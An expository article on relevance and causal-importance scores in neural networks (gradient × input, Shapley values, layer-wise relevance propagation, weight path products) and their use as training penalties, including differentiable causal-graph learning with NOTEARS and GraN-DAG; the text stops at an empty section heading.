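# Differentiable relevance and causal-importance scores in neural networks, and their use as training signals

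## Relevance, causal importance and the losses built on them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written together as θ. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the values passed from one unit of the network to another. Given an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, the network computes successive layers of intermediate numbers, the activations of its units, and then an output, such as a score for each possible label. Training lowers a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

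A relevance score is a number that credits part of a network's output to one input, unit, weight or internal concept. People mostly use such scores to inspect networks after training. But many of them are differentiable functions of the network's parameters θ, so gradient descent can raise or lower them during training. A developer can therefore use them to try to control what a network uses.

A score may describe a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, or the model's behaviour across a data set. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the standard terms for these, local and global explanations. Averaging local scores gives a global score, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If a word raises the predicted sentiment in half of the sentences and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its signed average is zero, although it matters in every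 sentence.

### Sensitivity, contribution and causal importance

An input can be "important" in at least three senses. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, measured by the partial derivative ∂y/∂x. Contribution is the share of the output's value that comes from the input, usually relative to a reference input (a baseline). Causal importance is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters the input, or a part of the network, and reruns the computation.

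Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An extra dollar in x₂ adds $10 to C and an extra dollar in x₁ adds $1.05, so C is far more sensitive to x₂. But if an investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, x₁ contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ only $10,000. Contribution here is the derivative multiplied by the amount invested, a score called gradient × input. For a linear function without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the same is true of piecewise linear functions that scale with their input (f(tx) = t·f(x) for t ≥ 0). For most other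 functions, the sum differs from the output.

Sensitivity can be zero even for an input that supplies the whole output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example y = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, because the cosine curve is flat at its peak. Yet sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the second term accounts for all of y. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) makes the general point that sensitivity explains how a function varies, not its value. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas contribution is measured in units of output.

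Measuring causal importance requires an intervention. If u(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present and D is the set of all inputs, the simplest removal score for input i is u(D) − u(D∖{i}). The score depends on what replaces the missing input, which could be zero, an average, or the value from another example. "Causal" here refers to interventions on the network, not to causes in the world. For example, changing the age in a patient's record from 70 to 30 while leaving forty years of medical history in place tests how the network responds, but provides no information about real 30-year-old patients. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that mistaking contribution scores for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

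### Two inputs that can each do the job alone

The three meanings can disagree even for a very simple function. Let y = max(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = x₂ = 1, and let removal mean setting an input to 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

A contribution rule has to divide that 1 between the two inputs. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, introduces the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds. Here an input adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each receives one half. Covert and colleagues list the properties that force this result. The shares must add up to the total, and inputs with identical effects must receive identical shares.

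Sensitivity has no single answer at the tie, since raising x₁ raises the output and lowering x₁ does not lower it. Software then follows a convention, and the outcome can depend on how a programmer wrote the function. Written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, the maximum sends all the sensitivity to x₁ if the derivative of ReLU at 0 counts as 0. Written as ½(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|), under the same convention for the absolute value, it gives each input one half. Lowering x₂ slightly, to 0.9, removes the tie, and the disagreement remains:

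| Score (x₁, x₂) | At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | undefined | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input | undefined | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Effect of removing one input | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

No rule that gives each input a single score can fix this, because such scores cannot capture interactions between inputs. At the tie, both scores must be 0 to predict the effect of removing either input alone, but they must add up to 1 to predict the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for five common methods, the scores predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly.

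Philosophers of causation call this structure overdetermination. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw, and either throw would have been enough to cause the outcome. Each bears a degree of responsibility of one half. Something similar happens in large networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a single attention layer of a language model (a layer that carries information between positions in a text) was disabled, another layer compensated. Removing one layer at a time will therefore understate the role of a layer with such a backup.

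Contribution scores err in the other direction, by giving credit to redundant variables. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ determines X₂ and X₂ determines X₃, each up to noise, and X₃ determines the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. Their Shapley values are nevertheless 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for X₃, because each on its own would help predict the outcome if X₃ were missing.

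It is harder to measure how far these meanings differ in an actual language model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites the model's activations as a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. They computed three contribution scores for a small neural classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these features. The scores agreed with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The scores correlated with the size of that effect at only 0.20 to 0.28 and showed no reliable relation to its direction. Scores for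 individual sentences tracked direction better than averaged scores, but the correlation was still only about 0.1. Part of the gap may come from the design, since the scores explained the classifier's output and the interventions acted on GPT-2's. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between methods as confirmation.

The choice of score matters more when the score is used in training. If a developer wants the maximum function to stop using x₁ and penalises the effect of removing x₁ alone, the penalty is already zero when x₁ ties with another input for the maximum, because removing x₁ doesn't change the output.

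### Adding a score to the loss

One reason to train on these scores is that a network can learn to rely on the wrong part of its input. In a well-known but apocryphal story, a network trained to tell wolves from dogs learns to recognise snow, because every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow and every dog on grass. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) created this problem deliberately by training a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background, regardless of the animal. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 suspected the snow. After they also saw which image regions had driven the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

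Explanations exposed the fault there but did not correct it, and more training on the same photographs would not have helped, because snow matched the labels as well as the animal did. In a simplified version, each photograph has an animal signal a, which is 1 for a wolf and −1 for a dog, and a stronger snow signal s, which is 3 on snow and −3 on grass. The network's output is w_a·a + w_s·s, and its target is 1 for wolves and −1 for dogs. Since every training wolf is on snow and every training dog is on grass, the squared error on each photograph is (w_a + 3w_s − 1)². This is zero both for w_a = 1, w_s = 0, which uses only the animal, and for w_a = 0, w_s = 1/3, which uses only the snow. Gradient descent from zero moves w_s three times as fast as w_a and stops at w_a = 0.1, w_s = 0.3. For a wolf on grass, the output is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the network labels it a dog.

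The remedy is to add a term that depends on the score:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ·Ω(R(θ))

L_task is the ordinary loss on the labels. R(θ) is one or more relevance or causal-importance scores, computed on the training examples with the current parameters. Ω turns the scores into a penalty, for instance by squaring those that ought to be zero, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the task loss. The explanation loss is λ·Ω(R(θ)). In the example, R can be the sensitivity to snow, w_s, and Ω can be its square. For any positive λ, the total loss then has a single minimum, at w_a = 1 and w_s = 0, and the model classifies the wolf on grass as a wolf. In harder problems the two terms conflict, and a finite λ may not reduce the unwanted score to zero.

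*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks by penalising the derivatives of the output with respect to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes a documented medical case in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because the hospitals behind the data usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The records were accurate, so only someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients could tell that the rule was dangerous.

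Gradient descent can act on the explanation loss only if R has a useful derivative with respect to θ, but R need not itself be computed from derivatives with respect to x. Take the network f(x) = θ₂·ReLU(θ₁x) with θ₁ and x positive. Its sensitivity to x is the derivative θ₁θ₂. Its removal score is f(x) − f(0) = θ₁θ₂x, which takes two runs of the network and no derivative in x. Both change smoothly with θ₁, so both can be used in training. A score that only reports whether an input ranks among the five most relevant stays constant as the parameters move and then jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. Removing an internal part is also all-or-nothing unless a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part, makes the removal gradual.

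### Concepts inside the network

Snow in a photograph occupies particular pixels, but sycophancy in a chatbot or an applicant's gender in a résumé has no fixed place in the input, so a developer has to look for these concepts in the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from those activations, such as the sentiment classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

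A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which activations change when the concept is present. A common estimate is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. This estimate may differ from the direction a probe learns for detecting the concept.

Reliance is how much a network's output depends on a concept, which is different from whether the network encodes that concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a résumé screener, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. They also built a real counterpart to the wolf story, a set of 2,066 bird photographs in which waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds always over land. After ordinary training, a modern vision network reached only 51.6%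 accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. To penalise reliance on the background, they measure how the output responds to changes along the background's concept direction and add the square of that response to the loss.

A low score is some evidence of low reliance, within the limits of the method, if the network was not trained to lower it. Training with an explanation loss weakens this evidence, because gradient descent can lower the score without changing the reliance. Suppose the snow classifier first computes an activation z = c·s and then adds w·z to its output, and the penalty is w², the squared sensitivity to z. Halving w and doubling c cuts the penalty to a quarter and changes no output on any photograph. Repeating this brings the score arbitrarily close to zero, while the classifier relies on snow as much as before. Researchers call this circumvention, and Fel and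 colleagues warn that a lower penalty does not establish that the unwanted behaviour or the concept is gone. Checking that requires other evidence, such as the network's output on a photograph of a wolf on grass.

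## Scores read from the weights alone

The penalty w² in the snow classifier covered only one of the two weights between the snow signal and the output, so gradient descent could shrink w and enlarge the other weight, c. The product |c|·|w| stays the same when w shrinks and c grows by the same factor, and a developer can compute it without running the network on any photograph. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019) builds a training signal from such products. Its method, GraN-DAG, searches for causal graphs in tables of data, but the score applies to any network made of successive layers of weights.

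### Path products and the connectivity matrix

A path is a route from an input to an output through one unit in each layer. Its path product is the product of the absolute values of the weights along it, which is zero exactly when at least one of those weights is zero. A network with two hidden layers of 10 units has 100 paths between each input and each output. Nobody needs to list them, because multiplying the weight matrices, with every entry replaced by its absolute value, adds up all the products at once:

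C = |W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾| … |W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾|

Here L is the number of hidden layers, and W⁽¹⁾ is the weight matrix of the first hidden layer. Entry C_ki of this connectivity matrix is the sum of all path products from input i to output k.

If C_ki = 0, output k does not depend on input i. No term in the sum is negative, so every term must be zero, and every path from i to k contains a zero weight. Call a unit reachable if a path of nonzero weights leads to it from input i. Output k is then unreachable. Every weight from a reachable unit to an unreachable one is zero, so an unreachable unit's value depends only on unreachable units in the layer below. Repeating this argument down to the input layer shows that output k depends only on inputs other than i, whatever activation function the network uses.

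C can be positive even when the output does not depend on the input. Suppose one input x feeds two linear hidden units with weight 1 each, and these feed the output with weights 1 and −1. Then C = 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, but the output is x − x = 0 for every x. Taking absolute values discards the signs that make the two paths cancel. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that this can also happen when a unit is saturated on all the data. For example, ReLU(x − 10) is 0 for every x between 0 and 1, yet the weights through that unit still add to C.

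So C can overstate a dependence, but it never understates one in a ReLU network. The derivative ∂y_k/∂x_i is a sum over the same paths. Each term is the signed product of the weights along a path, multiplied by the slopes of the activation functions. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so no term exceeds its path product in absolute value, and |∂y_k/∂x_i| ≤ C_ki wherever the derivative exists. If training reduces C_ki to 0.01, the sensitivity is at most 0.01 everywhere, even on inputs unlike the training data. Few other scores give this guarantee. It covers only input i, though, and the network could still use the same information from a neighbouring pixel. C is also the same for every photograph, so explaining a particular prediction requires a score that depends on the input.

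### What gradient descent does with a path product

For the path product |w₁||w₂|, the derivative with respect to w₁ is |w₂| when w₁ is positive and −|w₂| when it is negative. At w₁ = 0 the function has a kink, so the derivative is undefined. Lachapelle and colleagues compare this to the kink in ReLU and report that it caused no apparent problems in their experiments.

The kink in |w| at zero affects where training ends up. Under a squared penalty, the push towards zero weakens as the weight shrinks, but under the penalty |w| it stays constant. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.005 therefore alternates between 0.005 and −0.005. This overshooting is one reason these methods need a separate step that sets small entries to exactly zero.

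Let g(w) = w₁w₂w₃ be the output of a single-path network with weights 4, 1 and 0.5, so that the output is 2. The derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other two, which gives 0.5, 2 and 4. If the derivative is used as the score, the smallest weight gets the most credit, eight times as much as the largest. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 2 for all three. This matches the effect of removal, since setting any one of the weights to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0.

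When three weights are multiplied in a chain, all three are equally necessary to the product whatever their sizes, so the largest should not get more credit than the others.

The plain derivative is still the right measure for small changes to the weights. One gradient step of size 0.1 to lower g moves the weights to 3.95, 0.8 and 0.1, and the output falls from 2 to about 0.32, mostly because the smallest weight is now close to zero. Weight × derivative is more informative here for deciding which weights to prune.

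### From weights to a causal graph

Suppose biologists have measured 11 proteins in thousands of cells and want to know which proteins influence which. They can draw the answer as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Most methods assume the arrows never form a cycle, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The number of possible DAGs grows from 25 for three variables to more than 10¹⁸ for ten, which is why many earlier methods searched by adding or removing one arrow at a time.

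*DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) turned this search into a continuous optimisation problem. Its method, NOTEARS, predicts each variable as a weighted sum of the others and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the weights' absolute values. A nonzero weight w_ij represents an arrow from variable i to variable j.

The hard part is to rule out cycles with a differentiable function. Let A be a matrix of arrow strengths, none of them negative. The j-th diagonal entry of Aᵏ adds up the products of strengths along all round trips of k arrows that start and end at variable j. The matrix exponential is e^A = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, so its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of variables d plus a positive amount for every cycle. The graph is therefore acyclic exactly when

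h(A) = tr(e^A) − d = 0.

For two variables with an arrow of strength a in one direction and an arrow of strength b in the other, h is 2cosh(√(ab)) − 2, or roughly ab when both are small. It is zero if either arrow is absent. Its derivative with respect to a is roughly b, so the constraint pushes harder on the weaker arrow. NOTEARS uses squared weights as strengths, which keeps h smooth.

GraN-DAG keeps this constraint but replaces the weighted sums with neural networks and the squared weights with path products. It works as follows:

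1. Each variable X_j gets its own network, which receives all the other variables and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for X_j, such as the mean of a Gaussian. Training raises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that these distributions give to the data.
2. The algorithm computes the connectivity matrix of each network and sums it over the outputs. The result, A_ij, is the total strength of the paths from X_i into the network for X_j. If it is zero, that network ignores X_i and the graph has no arrow from i to j.
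3. Without a constraint, a cause and its effect would each help to predict the other, and the graph would have arrows both ways. The condition h(A) = 0 forbids this. Since h is a function of every weight in every network, gradient descent can act on it.
4. An augmented Lagrangian enforces the condition gradually. Training maximises the log-likelihood minus λh + (μ/2)h², starting from λ = 0 and μ = 0.001. When the objective stops improving on held-out data, the algorithm adds μh to λ. It also multiplies μ by 10 if h has not fallen by at least a tenth since the previous round. The rounds continue until h is at most 10⁻⁸.
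5. During training, the algorithm permanently blocks any input whose A_ij falls below 10⁻⁴. Afterwards it removes arrows from the weakest upwards until no cycle remains, and a significance test then deletes arrows that do not help to predict their target.

In the last step, Lachapelle and colleagues ranked arrows by the average absolute derivative of the likelihood over the data, which gave better graphs than ranking by A. Because of cancelling paths and saturated units, A_ij can be well above zero while the network for X_j barely responds to X_i. The method that introduced path products therefore uses them to guide training but not to rank the arrows.

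The researchers tested GraN-DAG on simulated data with nonlinear relationships, using 1,000 examples per data set. They measured error by structural Hamming distance, which counts missing, extra and reversed arrows. The error counts are averages over ten data sets for one type of random graph. CAM, an older method, searches over orderings of the variables and assumes that the effects of several causes add up.

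| Variables, expected arrows | GraN-DAG | CAM | NOTEARS | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| 10, 40 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| 50, 50 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 62.8 | 535.7 |
| 50, 200 | 102.6 | 98.8 | 202.3 | 708.4 |
| 100, 100 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 125.6 | 1,561.6 |
| 100, 400 | 206.6 | 186.4 | 387.8 | 2,380.9 |

GraN-DAG clearly beat NOTEARS, which can fit only linear relationships, but did about as well as CAM. Extra data helped GraN-DAG more than CAM. With 10,000 examples on graphs of 50 variables and about 200 arrows, GraN-DAG and CAM both made about 66 errors. The structural intervention distance counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph would mispredict the effect of an intervention. It was 453 for GraN-DAG and 808 for CAM.

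GraN-DAG's low error counts on larger graphs depend on two steps besides the path products. For graphs of 50 or more variables, it uses a separate statistical method to pick candidate causes before training, and it applies a significance test at the end. In an ablation study on graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows, it made 6.1 errors with both steps and 1,086.8 with neither, although there are only 1,225 pairs of variables. The number of mispredicted interventions hardly changed, at 29.3 with both steps and 31.6 with neither. Training had put the variables in roughly the right order but kept nearly every arrow that order allowed. The acyclicity constraint penalises only cycles, so nothing in the objective pushed extra arrows to zero when they formed no cycles.

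Results on real measurements were weaker. The data covered 11 proteins and phospholipids in 853 cells, and the accepted graph had 17 arrows. GraN-DAG made 13 errors, CAM made 12 and NOTEARS made 21. A graph with no arrows would have had 17 errors.

### First-layer norms and rescaling

Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, extended NOTEARS to neural networks in another way. They define the dependence of a function f_j on variable k as the overall size (L² norm) of its partial derivative with respect to that variable, which is zero exactly when f_j ignores it. For a neural network, they use a simpler substitute, the norm of the first-layer weights that leave input k. If these weights are all zero, the input cannot affect the output. Any network that ignores x_k can have these weights set to zero without changing the function it computes, because removing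 them has the same effect as setting x_k to 0.

Away from zero, the norm is much less informative. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). A developer can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the network's function unchanged. C is unchanged too, because every path through the unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight. The first-layer weights, however, change by a factor of c. Here is the network y = 2·ReLU(x) at x = 1, before and after rescaling with c = 0.01:

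| Quantity | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 0.01 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| First-layer norm | 1 | 0.01 |
| Derivative with respect to the first weight | 2 | 200 |
| First weight × its derivative | 2 | 2 |

A penalty on first-layer norms alone therefore has the same loophole as the penalty on w². After such an exchange, a fixed threshold may delete an input that the network uses heavily. If the later weights are penalised too, the exchange lowers the total penalty less. With sigmoid units the exchange is only approximate, though it is nearly exact where the sigmoid curve is almost straight.

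C does not have this problem with hidden units, but it depends on the inputs' units of measurement. If a researcher records a mass in grams instead of kilograms, the numbers become 1,000 times larger, so the weights on that input must be 1,000 times smaller to compute the same function, and C becomes 1,000 times smaller too.

### The objection from simulated data

The main objection to NOTEARS and its relatives also concerns units of measurement. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) argue that these methods did well on simulated data largely because the variances revealed which way the arrows pointed. In typical simulations, variance grows along the arrows because each variable accumulates the variation of everything above it in the causal chain. Minimising squared error favours arrows that point towards high-variance variables.

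Two variables are enough to show the effect. Let B = A + noise, where A and the noise each have variance 1, so that B has variance 2. With the correct arrow, from A to B, the unexplained variance is 1 for A and 1 for B, or 2 in total. With the reverse arrow, it is 2 for B and 0.5 for A, or 2.5 in total, so minimising squared error gives the correct direction. If A is instead recorded in units ten times smaller, its variance rises to 100. The total is then 100 + 1 = 101 for the correct arrow and 2 + 50 = 52 for the reverse arrow, so the change of units alone makes the method give the wrong direction.

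Reisach and colleagues measured how common this pattern is using varsortability, their term for the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations. A simple baseline matched NOTEARS by sorting variables by variance and regressing each on those before it. NOTEARS did far worse after they rescaled every variable to variance 1. On the protein data, varsortability was 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5.

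It is less clear how far the objection applies to GraN-DAG, because the comparison on rescaled data did not include it. On nonlinear simulated data, Reisach and colleagues ordered variables by variance and drew every arrow from lower to higher. This method mispredicted 7.7 interventions on sparse graphs and 25.2 on dense ones, compared with 27.9 and 63.1 for a random order. GraN-DAG's own figures, on similar but not identical data with 10 variables, were 1.7 and 21.8. Variance could therefore account for much of its success on the dense graphs, but probably not all of it on the sparse ones. GraN-DAG also estimates a separate noise level for each variable, and a linear method that does the same improved after rescaling.

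Using variance can be legitimate. *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* (2020) explains that the squared error in NOTEARS is equivalent to a Gaussian likelihood in which all variables have equal noise variances. If that assumption is true, variance carries information about the causal order, and the data determine the graph. But researchers can rarely check the assumption, and changing a variable's units breaks it. Standardising the data doesn't fully repair a benchmark either. Reisach and colleagues show that in simulated causal chains, the correlations between neighbours still tend to increase in the direction of the arrows.

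The broadest later test supports the objection on this point. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) ran 12 methods, including GraN-DAG and neural NOTEARS, more than 70,000 times on over 2,400 simulated data sets. They violated eight assumptions in turn, for example by adding hidden common causes, measurement errors or missing values. Differentiable methods performed well except when they rescaled the variables. For their linear simulations, they drew weights from the same range as Reisach and colleagues did, so informative variances may have helped the methods in the other tests too.

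Another response was to replace the prediction error. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) instead compares the graph with statistical tests of which variables are independent, either outright or given one other variable. It reports strong results on small samples and better results than its baselines on the protein data.

The same work criticises sums over paths when the entries of A are probabilities that an arrow exists. Suppose the arrow from X to Z has probability 0.5, and Z certainly leads to Y both directly and through W. The two path probabilities add up to 1, but Y is reachable from X only half the time, because both paths need the same uncertain arrow. The sum can still be used to test for acyclicity, which depends only on whether it is zero, but it shouldn't be read as a probability of connection.

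### Dependence in the network and causes in the data

A zero in C proves that a network ignores an input, but the weights alone cannot establish that an arrow in a learned graph describes the world correctly. Lachapelle and colleagues' proof that GraN-DAG's objective recovers the true graph assumes strong conditions, including no hidden variables, the right family of distributions, unlimited data and an exact solution to the optimisation problem.

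The variables A and B from the earlier example show why such conditions matter. If all the noise is Gaussian, B = A + noise gives exactly the same joint distribution as A = 0.5·B + noise, with suitable noise variances. The path product is 1 in a model that predicts B from A and 0.5 in a model that predicts A from B. Both models fit the data perfectly, so more data of this kind cannot show which variable is the cause.

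The difference matters in medicine. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) uses neural NOTEARS to infer causal relationships from first-layer weights. Suppose a graph inferred this way contained an arrow from a drug to heart failure. Doctors may prescribe the drug to patients whose hearts are already failing, and the records may not show how ill those patients were. The arrow would still be useful to a developer who wants the network to stop using prescription data, but a doctor could not decide from it whether to stop prescribing the drug.

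## Relevance passed backwards through the network, and how to differentiate it

The connectivity matrix C gives an input the same credit on every example, which is too coarse for many uses. In *Deep Relevance Regularization*, Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell breast tumours from ovarian tumours by their mass spectra, in which each input measures the ions at one position on a mass scale. The researchers wanted each position's score to be able to vary between spectra.

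They used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP divides the output for one example among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the inputs.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

Write a_j for the activation of unit j and w_jk for the weight from unit j to unit k in the layer above. Leaving biases aside for now, unit k first computes the sum z_k = Σ_j a_j·w_jk and then applies its activation function. LRP has four steps:

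1. Run the network on the example and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output unit to the output itself.
3. Divide the relevance R_k of each unit k among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to z_k. Unit j receives (a_j·w_jk / z_k)·R_k.
4. Add up what unit j receives from all the units above it. The result is R_j. Repeat the division for the next layer down.

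The shares of each unit's relevance add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, in which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

In the small network f = v·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, v = 1 and both inputs equal to 1, the hidden unit computes 2 + 1 = 3, and the output is 3. The hidden unit therefore has relevance 3. The first input supplied two thirds of that unit's sum and the second one third, so their relevances are 2 and 1.

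Dividing by z_k can produce very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a unit, and a bias (a constant added to the sum) contributes 0.99, so the unit's activation is 1. If its relevance is also 1 and the rule divides by the inputs' sum of 0.01, the inputs receive relevances of 500 and −499. These add up to 1, as conservation requires, but each is 100 times the input's contribution.

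In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) identify division by small values as the main weakness of the basic rule. They applied the rule to a digit classifier with 91% accuracy on held-out images and found that the highest-scoring pixels represented the digits poorly.

The usual remedy is to add a small stabiliser ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With ε = 0.24, the denominator in the example becomes 0.25 and the scores become 20 and −19.96. Their total is only 0.04, so the stabiliser has absorbed 96% of the relevance. Another variant, the γ rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1 it doubles them, so 5 and −4.99 become 10 and −4.99, and the scores are about 2 and −1. Nyiri and Gibaru's own rule divides by the number of incoming connections instead of the sum. This avoids small denominators but preserves the total only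 up to a multiplicative factor.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Hobson (2022) shows this by tracking relevance divided by activation, instead of relevance itself, in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

Let c_j = R_j / a_j. Replacing each R in the LRP rule by a·c and dividing both sides by a_j gives

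c_j = Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k.

For a ReLU unit, a_k / z_k is 1 when z_k is positive and 0 when it is negative. Those are also the slopes of ReLU on either side of zero. The equation is therefore the chain rule, which ordinary backpropagation uses to compute derivatives. At the output, c is the output divided by itself, or 1, which is also the derivative of the output with respect to itself. So c_j equals ∂f/∂a_j in every layer, and the relevance of input i is

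R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

In the small network, the derivatives are 2 and 1 and both inputs are 1, so the relevances are again 2 and 1. This version never divides by a small sum, so it needs no stabiliser. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that the result also holds with max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values.

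The equivalence let Etmann and colleagues compute LRP scores for their tumour classifier with standard differentiation software. Multiplying by the input also solved a problem with plain derivatives. They measure the change in output per ion, but a fixed number of extra ions may be a huge change for a rare molecule and a tiny change for a common one.

With other activation functions, the two scores differ. LRP uses a_k / z_k, the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the activation curve, whereas the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point. For tanh at z = 2, these are 0.48 and 0.07, so LRP passes back almost seven times as much. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the equivalence fails on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

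Where the equivalence does hold, LRP has the same instability as the gradient. Take f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.0001, the output and both relevances are zero. At x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 1, the output is only 0.0001, but the relevances are 1.0001 and −1. Gibaru and Nyiri tested stability on VGG-16, an older image classifier, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The basic rule's relevance map changed by 1.5%, and the other rules' maps changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

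### Relevance that belongs to a bias

Biases break the conservation rule because they contribute to the output without belonging to any input. For f = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the output is 2, but gradient × input gives x a relevance of 3. Leaving the bias out of the denominator in LRP restores the total, but only by assigning the bias's contribution to the inputs, which is how the inputs in the earlier example got scores of 500 and −499.

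Hobson proposes two repairs. One treats every bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. The lower layers pass this constant unchanged to the layer with the bias. In the example, x has relevance 3, the constant has relevance −1, and the total is 2 again. For any ReLU network, the output equals the sum of x_i·∂f/∂x_i over the inputs plus the sum of b·∂f/∂b over the biases. The developer gets a map of the relevant inputs and a separate list of relevant biases, or one total for the biases if they all share a constant. The separate list matters because a map of the inputs alone can look complete even when a bias supplied most of the output.

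The other repair compares the example with a baseline input, such as a blank image or the average of the data set. The developer runs the network on both and replaces the slope of each activation function g with the slope between the two runs:

(g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the sums that a unit computes on the example and on the baseline. The bias is the same in both, so it cancels in z − z′. The relevance of an input is its difference from the baseline multiplied by the value propagated back to it, and the relevances add up to f(x) − f(x′). For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the sums are 2 and −1, the slope is 2/3, and the relevance of x is 3·2/3 = 2. With a baseline of 2, the relevance is 1. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017) uses differences from a baseline in a similar way.

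The constant input requires no baseline but leaves part of the output unexplained by any real input. The baseline method explains only how the output differs from the baseline's output, and someone has to choose that baseline. It also complicates training, because the baseline's activations change whenever the parameters do, so the derivative has to include the runs on both the input and the baseline.

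### Differentiating a score by hand

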